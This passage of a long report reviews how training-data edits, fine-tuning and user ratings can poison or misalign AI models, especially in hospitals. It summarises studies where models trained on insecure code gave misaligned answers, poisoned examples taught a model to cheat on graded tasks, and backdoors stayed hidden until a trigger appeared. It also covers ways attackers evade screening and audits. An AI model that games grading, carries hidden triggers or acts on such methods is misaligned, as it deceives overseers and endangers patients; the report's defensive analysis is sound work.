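An authorised expert might have a financial motive to manipulate a model. In *SoK*, a review of research on the security of medical AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest that practitioners could manipulate a model's output to justify unnecessary tests and treatment, or to bill fraudulently for services nobody received. They cite a US case in which 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, were charged over fraud that cost $1.6 billion. The charges concerned false claims, not tampering with models, but they suggest that some clinicians would have a reason to tamper. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) describes insiders as perhaps the most challenging attackers, partly because they know how the system works.

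An attacker might steal an expert's login. In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) examined public records of 44 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. Twelve had used valid accounts, whose log entries look just like a legitimate user's.

An outsider may not need an account if an honest expert accepts false records. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe false symptoms. The clinics record these symptoms, and the health system later trains its models on the records. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and list no precedent for it.

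| Position | What the attacker needs | Whom the log names |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised expert | A motive | The attacker |
| Stolen account | An expert's login | The expert who owns the account |
| Outsider with false records | An honest expert who accepts them | The honest expert |

Chang and colleagues also asked 106 US healthcare workers how feasible it would be for different people to alter the data used to train medical AI, on a scale from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). Cybercriminals averaged 5.1, healthcare practitioners 4.8 and patients 2.2. Respondents thought it much less feasible for practitioners to access the model directly, rating this 3.3. These ratings are opinions, and few of the respondents are likely to have seen a model in training. A steering interface narrows the gap between access to the data and access to the model, because anyone who can edit the data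 and start retraining can change the model without editing its parameters directly.

### Steering towards a billing or staffing target

Some people may misuse the interface without wanting to damage the model. Suppose a hospital receives a payment for each patient it enrols in a diabetes prevention programme, and a manager wants the model to flag more people. The manager could accept the automated correction that adds artificial diabetic patients. If this raises the share of diabetic patients in the training data from a third to half, the odds of diabetes in the data double, from 1:2 to 1:1. The retrained model will then estimate roughly double the previous odds of diabetes for each patient.

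A woman whose predicted risk was 40% had odds of 0.67. Doubling them gives 1.33, or a risk of 57%. If the hospital enrols everybody above 50%, she now qualifies, though her health has not changed. A manager short of nurses could decline the same correction to keep the number of patients down.

Balancing the data and leaving it alone are both common among developers, so either choice is technically defensible. Nobody has falsified a record, and a reviewer who looked only at the edit would have little reason to object. The reviewer would learn more by comparing how many patients the model flags before and after the edit, especially if they knew who gained from the change.

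### Does the interface add risk?

The risk of giving experts write access to training data depends on what they could do before. A nurse who enters blood pressures into patient records can already influence any model the hospital trains on those records. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) notes that adding new samples may be relatively easy for an attacker, while changing existing training data may be difficult or impossible. A steering interface removes much of that difficulty by letting the nurse delete hundreds of records that other people entered and then retrain the model.

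Each additional editor also adds an account that someone could misuse or steal. If each account independently had a 1% chance of misuse in a given year, a hospital with 30 accounts would have a 26% chance of at least one case. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with the number of accounts whatever the true figure is.

The dashboard may also help an attacker. Someone who slips false data into another organisation's model usually has to guess its effect, whereas a steering user sees the updated dashboard and can try again if the score has dropped enough to raise suspicion. Chang and colleagues treat access to explanations as a separate attacker capability because it can make other attacks more effective. The Leuven dashboard does not show error rates for separate groups, so an attacker who wanted to harm one group would get only indirect feedback. Adding those rates seems worthwhile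 because, although they would help this attacker, they would also help anyone looking for the damage.

Harmful edits are hard to recognise because they can be identical to honest ones, as with the nurse who set an age limit of 80. Security staff often look for unusual behaviour, such as a receptionist downloading thousands of files. Steering accounts are meant for changing training data, so an attack through one may not look unusual.

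It is less clear that small datasets make attacks easier. Abtahi and colleagues summarise laboratory experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model, typically with success rates of at least 60%. They report that success depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data. If that also held for the diabetes model, a small table would make an attack easier to spot, because 250 false records would add about a third to a table of 768 patients but only 0.025% to a dataset of a million images.

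However, those experiments mostly concerned large neural networks and backdoors. A targeted attack on a rare group may need far fewer changes, since deleting a few dozen records could remove the whole group. So small datasets probably make it easier to harm a minority by deletion, but harder to hide many false records.

However, users of a steering interface can normally be identified. A developer who collects text from the web often can't find out who wrote a false passage or why, whereas a hospital can look up which account set an age limit and when. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* points out that activity logs and role-based limits constrain even insiders. Being traceable should deter an authorised expert more than someone using her stolen password, and the log only becomes useful once somebody suspects a problem.

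Whether the interface adds risk overall therefore depends on what it replaces. A hospital that starts relying on edits from named nurses probably reduces its risk if it used to train its model on anonymous web data, but probably increases it if only two engineers could previously change the table.

### Why average accuracy misses a targeted attack

If an attacker makes the model wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 1% of cases, overall accuracy falls by at most one point, or by 0.8 points if the model was already wrong about a fifth of them. A test set of 154 patients has a standard error of 3.2 points, which would easily hide this fall. There is also a 21% chance that the test set contains nobody from the group, in which case the attack wouldn't affect the score at all. To reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, half the 0.8-point fall, the hospital would need a test set of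 about 10,000 patients. Comparing the old and new models on the same patients is more sensitive, but retraining usually changes some other answers too, and those changes can be larger than the one caused by the attack.

Testing five patients from the affected group could be enough to reveal the failure, but the tester would have to think of checking that group. A model that was still 80% accurate for the group would get five randomly chosen members all wrong only about once in 3,000 tries. Backdoors are harder to find this way. If ordinary patients' records don't contain the trigger, adding more of them to the test set won't reveal it.

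### Attacks in the laboratory

Active learning saves experts' time by having the model select the new cases it is least sure about for people to label. The developer then retrains the model on those cases. Security researchers tested whether an outsider could exploit this process to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. They submitted normal-looking images with a faint pattern. The retrained classifiers were as accurate as before on ordinary images, but gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 90% of the images with the pattern. In one experiment, the attacker's images made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

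The researchers also sent 1,000 images, some with the pattern and some without, to workers on a commercial labelling platform. The workers gave the attacker's desired label to 98.1% of the images with the pattern, about the same as their 99.1% success rate on clean images. The desired label correctly described what they saw, so more expert labellers would probably have chosen it too. Rejecting unusual images wouldn't be a good defence either, since those are often the most useful for training the model.

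This result probably applies better to X-rays than to the diabetes table, because a pattern is easier to hide in an image's many thousands of pixels than in a patient's row of eight values, which a nurse can read.

Insiders can also supply false labels. In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, Ferdinan and Kocoń simulated this using Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotion. The simulated malicious annotators marked comments as negative if they contained any of 15 common words, such as "government". In one experiment, the share of malicious annotators ranged from none to half. The researchers trained some models on the text alone and others on the text plus the annotator's identity, then tested them all on labels from genuine annotators.

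The models that learned annotators' identities did better at every level of attack, and their lead grew as the number of attackers rose. Some of that lead existed without attackers, presumably because people honestly disagree about emotions. The lead's growth is therefore better evidence than the lead itself that knowing who gave each label helped limit the damage. This gives some support for keeping names attached to data in a steering system. But these models predict how a particular person would label a comment, while a diabetes model has to give one answer for each patient. A hospital also wouldn't know in advance which annotators were genuine.

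Few of the medical experiments resemble steering. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* describes an earlier study that poisoned six conventional models for diagnosing hypothyroidism, aiming to prevent the diagnosis. This is perhaps closest to an attack on the diabetes model, which also uses a conventional algorithm. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) trained a classifier on altered images of skin lesions and report that its precision and recall fell. They tested one type of model on five categories and show the drop only in charts, so it is hard to estimate from their study how large the effect would be elsewhere.

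### A limit on learning from poisoned data

Better algorithms can reduce the damage from poisoning, but only up to a point. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training data and one case the model will have to predict. The attacker can change a share η (eta) of the training examples to make the model get that case wrong.

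The damage depends on how flexible the model is. Its *VC dimension*, d, is the largest number of cases for which the available rules can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the only rules are "always yes" and "always no", d is 1. If the rules compare a weighted sum of the eight diabetes variables with a cut-off, d is 9. The *excess error* is the model's error rate minus that of the best available rule when nobody has tampered with the data.

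Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, for the hardest data, even the best learning method has an excess error of about

√(d × η)

up to a maximum of 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that if one of the available rules is always right, the error is only about d × η.

| Share of examples changed (η) | Flexibility (d) | Some rule is always right: d × η | No rule is always right: √(d × η) |
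|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% | 30% |

The last column is the relevant one for most of medicine, because two women with the same eight values may have different diagnoses. The percentages show how the error grows and are not forecasts for a particular model.

The square root comes from a guessing game. A learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and has to guess the result of one more. An attacker knows that result and can change 1% of the tosses the learner sees. A good learner will nearly always guess tails if less than 40% of the tosses are heads, and nearly always guess heads if more than 60% are, so its chance of guessing heads has to rise from near zero to near one between those points.

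By changing 1% of the tosses, the attacker can move the share of heads up or down by one point, which is a range of two points. There are ten such ranges between 40% and 60%, so in at least one of them the learner's chance of guessing heads must rise by about ten points. If the coin's true bias lies in the middle of that range, the attacker lowers the share of heads when the answer is heads and raises it when the answer is tails. This makes the learner wrong about five points more often. (The table gives 10% for this case because the formula leaves out constants.)

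A larger dataset doesn't remove the limit if the attacker can still change the same share of it. The best method also needs some randomness. If a method always produces the same model from the same data, an attacker can make the chosen prediction fail almost every time by changing even a small share of the examples.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the attacker can alter individual records and the data are especially hard to learn from. A nurse using manual steering has less precise control, but she can delete far more than 1% of the table, such as the 49% of patients with an insulin reading of zero. The theorem covers changed records, not deleted ones, but if she could change that many, its formula would give no guarantee for a model with a d of 9.

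### Threat analyses and recorded attacks

Abtahi and colleagues base their analysis on 41 security studies and eight scenarios they constructed. The studies are evidence that poisoning works in laboratories, mostly on standard text and image datasets, including some medical images. The scenarios apply those results to hospitals. In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a dataset of a million, and a model then misses pneumonia in certain demographic groups. In another, someone changes 500 to 1,000 historical transplant records so that a model favours particular centres.

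Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are not documented incidents, and they rate their confidence in each as medium or low. Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is also a judgement, not a measurement. They consider insiders who contribute data through their normal work and have no access to the training system. Someone using a steering interface can start retraining and see the result, so in that respect the analysis may understate the risk from such interfaces.

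Rahi and colleagues count recorded attacks on healthcare, none of which was on a clinical model. They extend their findings to AI by matching the hackers' techniques to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This suggests that the same groups could reach a hospital's training data, but doesn't show that any of them has tried to change it.

Research has also paid little attention to models like the diabetes model. Of the 109 security studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed, about 36% concerned diagnosis from images and only 2% concerned disease risk prediction. Health organisations do take poisoning seriously. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites November 2025 guidance in which a coalition of more than 400 of them lists model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices. The public seems less worried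 about poisoning. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about such concerns and classed about 7% under security vulnerabilities, compared with 32% under human oversight.

None of these studies and analyses reports an attack through a domain expert's steering interface. This is only weak evidence that such interfaces are safe, because systems like the Leuven one are still mainly research prototypes and attackers have had few opportunities. A hospital that discovered a harmful edit might also reasonably attribute it to an honest mistake.

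## Language models adapted with users' data and ratings

An expert who edits the diabetes table can change only predictions about diabetes, because the model produces nothing else. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can summarise a discharge letter, write code and answer questions about poisons. It uses the same internal numbers, or parameters, for all of these tasks, so training it on one subject can change how it handles the others.

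The developer has already trained the language model on billions of words that the expert will never see or edit. She can supply example requests with the answers she wants, for fine-tuning, or she can rate the model's answers, and the developer may use those ratings to train it further. A few hundred examples or ratings, though a tiny fraction of the training data, can be enough to change the model's behaviour on subjects she never mentioned.

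### Harmless examples that weaken safety training

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models still refuse such requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

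The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly did slightly less damage. Malware and fraud were among the subjects where refusals weakened most.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two mid-sized open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. It compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which needs less computing power, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with four options per question.

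| Model and method | Harmful requests obeyed: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU: before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 65.3% |
| Qwen, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety collapses while knowledge mostly survives. This fairly describes Qwen after 100 examples, when its MMLU score had fallen by less than five points. It doesn't fit Llama after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which scored 28%, barely better than guessing. Nobody would use such a model. Llama with LoRA is more worrying for a clinic because it lost only about three points on MMLU but complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. A test of its knowledge alone would have found little wrong.

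More safety training beforehand gave little protection. The researchers trained some versions on extra refusals until those versions obeyed none of the test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the same versions obeyed between 60% and 86% of the requests.

However, repairing the damage took few examples. Ten examples of safe behaviour reduced the rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one Llama version, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Guo and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them, and the ease of repair supports this. They also copied the final layer's activity from a safe model into a fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its leaning towards refusal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because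 a model computes its next word almost directly from that layer. A repaired model with a rate of zero might also refuse harmless questions, although scores on general tests mostly held steady.

Models fine-tuned for medicine are a closer comparison, because Alpaca is not a medical dataset. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores models on the safety of their replies in Japanese medical conversations. Medical fine-tuning lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical fine-tuning evidently weakens safety in some models but not others, so developers can't assume that a fine-tuned model is as safe as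 the original.

### Narrow bad examples, broad bad conduct

A model that has lost its refusals still produces harmful content only when someone requests it. Training on bad answers about one subject can have a stranger effect, making a model misaligned well beyond that subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported this effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

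Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions and acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm, so the 20% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in everyday use.

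Secure code did not have this effect. More surprisingly, the same insecure code did not have it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the examples' apparent intent as well as their content. If they are right, a hospital that wants to train a model on deliberately wrong answers, perhaps to help students practise spotting errors, should state in each request that it wants wrong answers.

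The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to obey such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A clinic that checks only whether its model refuses such requests would therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Other teams have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical, legal, financial and security advice. According to the review by Betley and colleagues, one team reached misalignment rates of up to 40% in models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty while it wrote reduced the rate to 20.8% at best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,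 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which might eventually help testers choose which questions to check.

One of the follow-up studies found that at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before the model became broadly misaligned. An honest nurse's file with errors in one answer out of twenty would be far below that threshold. A file drawn entirely from withdrawn guidelines would be closer, though it isn't clear that outdated advice would affect a model the way malicious advice does. Language models also wrote at least part of most of the datasets in these studies. When one team used wrong answers written by people, the model still became broadly misaligned, but it also tended to become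 incoherent, which a user would probably notice.

Misaligned answers were more common when a question's format resembled that of the training data. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on structured referral forms should therefore write some of its test questions in that format, because testing only with ordinary chat may understate how often the model gives misaligned answers.

### Stricter curation without a better model

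Responding to these results by discarding every doubtful example can also cause problems, as Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) found in *IKS-Instruct*. They built a dataset for teaching Indian Knowledge Systems, such as traditional methods of recitation and mental arithmetic, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on successive versions. Five other language models then scored the fine-tuned models out of ten on 1,201 test items.

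| Version of the dataset | Examples | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13,882 | 6.39 |
| 1.7 | About 20,000 | 6.33 |
| 2.1, strictly curated | 7,130 | 6.12 |

Before filtering, 67% of the automatically generated arithmetic demonstrations contained errors, so the curators removed most of this material. Several measures of data quality improved, but the model trained on the curated version scored lowest.

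The differences are small, and the versions also varied in size and language. Tamil made up about 61% of version 1.1 but 15% of the later full dataset, so it's impossible to say how much the curation mattered. The number of examples per technique may be part of the explanation. The researchers found that the model needed roughly 200 to 500 good examples of a teaching technique to perform it reliably. If the examples were spread evenly over the 41 techniques, version 1.1 would have about 339 for each and the curated version about 174.

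The nurse who deletes her oldest patients' records to improve a quality rating makes a similar trade-off. In both cases the remaining data may be cleaner but no longer cover everything the model has to do. The result suggests replacing wrong answers where possible, and comparing models before and after the change instead of relying on dataset scores.

### Ratings that change the model for everyone

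*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack by an ordinary user who could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but had no other access to the model or its training data. The simulation tested two assumptions. The first is that rating an answer is safer than supplying one, because the rater can't write anything into the training data. The second is that when a service pools ratings from all its users, as many do, the other ratings will outweigh those of a single malicious person.

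The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. The researchers retrained the model on all the ratings, then tested it with questions. A provider would serve the retrained model to all its customers, so any change would affect other users as well as the attacker.

The false ratings worked well on multiple-choice questions. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before retraining and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Adding ordinary ratings gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still produced the false news 73% of the time.

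In open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use these models, the false facts mostly disappeared. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, they turned up in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was different. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions, perhaps because preferring one familiar habit over another is easier than learning a new fact. (The multiple-choice figure for insecure code was 53%, but with two options a coin toss would give 50%.)

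The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. Hillel and colleagues repeated one experiment with DPO, which learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The false claim then appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. That 11% is far below the 51% with KTO, although the researchers call the two methods comparable. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that DPO doesn't remove the vulnerability altogether.

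*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs rather than experiments to bound the number of false preferences an attacker would need to steer a model toward a chosen behaviour. It compares DPO with the older method, which trains a second model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model to produce responses the second model rates highly. When the attacker's goal is far from the model's original behaviour, DPO tends to keep the model closer to that original behaviour. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can construct whatever comparisons are most useful, so the bounds are little help in estimating what someone could do by clicking a thumbs-up button.

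These attacks matter most to a firm that retrains a model on votes from the public. A clinic that collects ratings only from its own staff can see when one account has supplied 200 of them, and it can limit each account's contribution. Someone with 50 accounts would be harder to spot. Honest ratings are also risky, because people may reward answers that flatter them. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of this problem in GPT-4o.

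### Medical misinformation in the original training text

Most clinics will never train a language model from scratch, so they depend on the data its developer collected. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they did as well as models trained on the original text on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

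According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 31 billion and 105 billion tokens, respectively. These models were small even in 2025. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* cites a 4.8% increase in harmful content from about 2,000 false articles on vaccines, while TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Both may be right, since the first figure is an increase and the second is a share of all answers, but neither suggests that a poisoned model would be wrong most of the time.

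As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%. Roughly one in five flagged passages was therefore harmless. Doctors could probably tolerate that rate if the flags only prompted them to check again.

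Studies disagree about whether larger models need more poisoned text. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, costing under $100 to generate. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, which assumes that the attack depends on the share of false text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean training text. This constant number may not carry over to medical misinformation, which has to compete with all the other training text about a disease, whereas a backdoor needs to work only when its trigger appears. If it does carry over, the larger attack might need no more articles than the smaller one.

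### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Souly's result suggests that clean data may fail to dilute poison, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make the poison take effect. In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered Michael in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

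The same thing happened with other behaviours. The table gives rates when the trigger, such as Michael's name, was present.

| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other digits as 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

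The third row is the most relevant to safety. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under an instruction that told it only to pass the grading. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture that produced the 15.7% contained 194 poisoned ones. Cutting the number of poisoned examples by four fifths more than doubled the misbehaviour under that instruction, but under a normal one the model behaved much as it had before the training.

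The explanation is that when two features always occur together in the training examples, training tends to attach the odd behaviour to the more prominent one. If every example is a list of numbers for Michael, the more prominent feature is the list, so the behaviour doesn't appear in an ordinary conversation, which contains no list. Adding clean lists for other users rules out the lists as the cause and leaves Michael as the feature linked to the behaviour.

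Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists blaming the task or the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples:

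| Clean examples | Match with the poisoned task (q) | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |

The formula has the right shape, but the researchers chose its constants for illustration, so its close match with the German experiment doesn't test it. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b, the other language model they tried, learned the German habit without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

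The models were small and the datasets artificial, but the result makes the 75% threshold for insecure code less reassuring. Mixing in good examples may stop a model from misbehaving in general while leaving or creating misbehaviour that depends on a cue.

Such a cue can also arise by accident. Suppose a hospital combines training files from ten departments, each with its own letter template, and one department's answers are systematically bad. The model could learn to give bad answers only when that department's template appears, because the files from the other nine pair different templates with better answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this. The hospital could still record each example's source in a separate log that isn't given to the model.

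### What screening can miss

*How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a 2025 tutorial for clinicians, advises removing any example with harmful content. This is sensible, and an expert is the best person to notice a dangerous dose. But Clarke's experiments show that harm can depend on the other examples in the dataset, so screening examples one at a time can miss it.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety while evading detection entirely. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose training effects conflicted least with safety. This helped in most of their comparisons, but every resulting model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

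Data written by another model may carry traits that readers cannot detect. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. This transfer seems to require that both models start from the same original model, which can easily happen by accident. For example, a firm might use a provider's model to write training examples and then fine-tune that same model on them. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

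### What providers check

When a customer fine-tunes a commercial model, the provider runs the training and can inspect both the uploaded file and the resulting model. OpenAI was already screening uploads in 2023, but Qi and colleagues got 100 openly harmful examples past the screening. They separately tested OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled all 100 as harmful when asked to judge them, so a better screen was already possible. A second file of ten innocuous-looking examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from zero to 87%, and neither GPT-4 nor any other tool they tried flagged that file.

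The researchers told OpenAI about these gaps before publishing, and its checks may have improved a great deal since. Customers can't tell from a three-year-old experiment, so they should ask the provider whether it screens uploads, tests the finished model, or does both, and whether the tests cover unprompted misconduct as well as refusals of harmful requests.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes having an AI agent investigate the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one, then rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent's instructions include checking whether the model responds harmfully to innocent requests and whether any misalignment spreads beyond one subject. The paper doesn't show that any provider uses this check.

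Testing the finished model can also miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues put a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful instructions without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%. The rate rose to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

### Which results matter to a clinic

Suppose a clinic uses LoRA to fine-tune an open model of about 8 billion parameters on 5,000 of its own discharge letters, on its own computers, so no provider checks anything. The closest evidence is Guo's comparison, in which a model trained this way obeyed 45% of harmful requests if it started as Llama and 9% if it started as Qwen. The letters are more uniform than Alpaca's mixture of tasks and might weaken refusals more or less than Alpaca did. Weaker refusals would hardly matter if doctors used the model only to summarise letters, but they would matter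 if patients could chat with it. In either case, adding a few dozen examples of refusals to the training data takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

Emergent misalignment is much less likely here because honest letters don't contain anything like thousands of consistently harmful answers. A law firm that trained a model on its opponents' worst arguments, without labeling them as such, might have more reason to test for it.

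Misinformation from the original training text is harder to deal with, because the clinic can't see that text or remove it by editing its own file. Exam-style benchmarks may not reveal the problem. Domain experts have an advantage here over any general safety check, including a provider's. A provider can test whether the model will help with fraud, but it probably doesn't know which of the clinic's protocols changed last spring. A nurse reading the model's answers about those protocols would notice any errors at once.

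## Review, approval and reversal of changes to the data

Participants in the Leuven experiments could edit the data, retrain the model and see the new score without anyone else looking at the change. A hospital would want other people and some automatic checks to review a nurse's edit before it affects the model its doctors use. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend several such measures but didn't test any of them experimentally, so most of the evidence comes from other settings, such as medication checks, labelling projects and Wikipedia.

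### What the researchers proposed and what users asked for

In their 2025 paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend keeping steering systems in "controlled environments", with oversight from both AI experts and domain experts. They don't define the term, but a sensible version would let approved staff work on a copy of the data, separate from the model in use on the wards. They also want edits to be approved by groups of healthcare experts, with advice from AI experts, and recorded in a version history like the ones programmers use.

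Some of these ideas came from users. Besides the six *EXMOS* interviewees who wanted more emphasis on changes in the number of patients, four of the 30 wanted group decisions or peer approval, and three wanted a history of versions they could return to. These counts are low, but people who don't mention an idea in an open interview aren't necessarily against it. One interviewee described almost the whole approval process, in which individuals suggest changes and a responsible group of nurses and doctors tries them out before accepting or declining them. Bhattacharya and colleagues adopted this as a guideline, with a panel of lead doctors, lead nurses or medical researchers. Their prototype could already restore the default data, but not the versions in between.

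The 2025 paper also proposes hybrid steering, which combines manual control with automated corrections. Neither *EXMOS* nor the 2025 study compared this combination with manual steering alone. The interviews suggest why it might appeal to users, since 14 interviewees valued the flexibility of manual edits, while 12 found automated corrections easier and faster but harder to understand.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Danger it leaves |
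|---|---|---|
| Restricted environment | Unchecked edits reaching patients | Bad edits by people who have access |
| Warning about lost records | Slips of the slider | Deliberate deletions |
| Review by an AI expert | Overfitting and technical errors | Mistakes about medicine |
| Peer approval or group consensus | One person's mistake, bias or sabotage | Blind spots that the whole group shares |
| Access limits and logs | Misuse by named staff | Stolen accounts |
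| Version history with rollback | Lasting damage from a bad edit | Harm that nobody notices |
| Hybrid steering | Errors in routine manual work | Poor corrections that users accept too readily |

### One edit from suggestion to release

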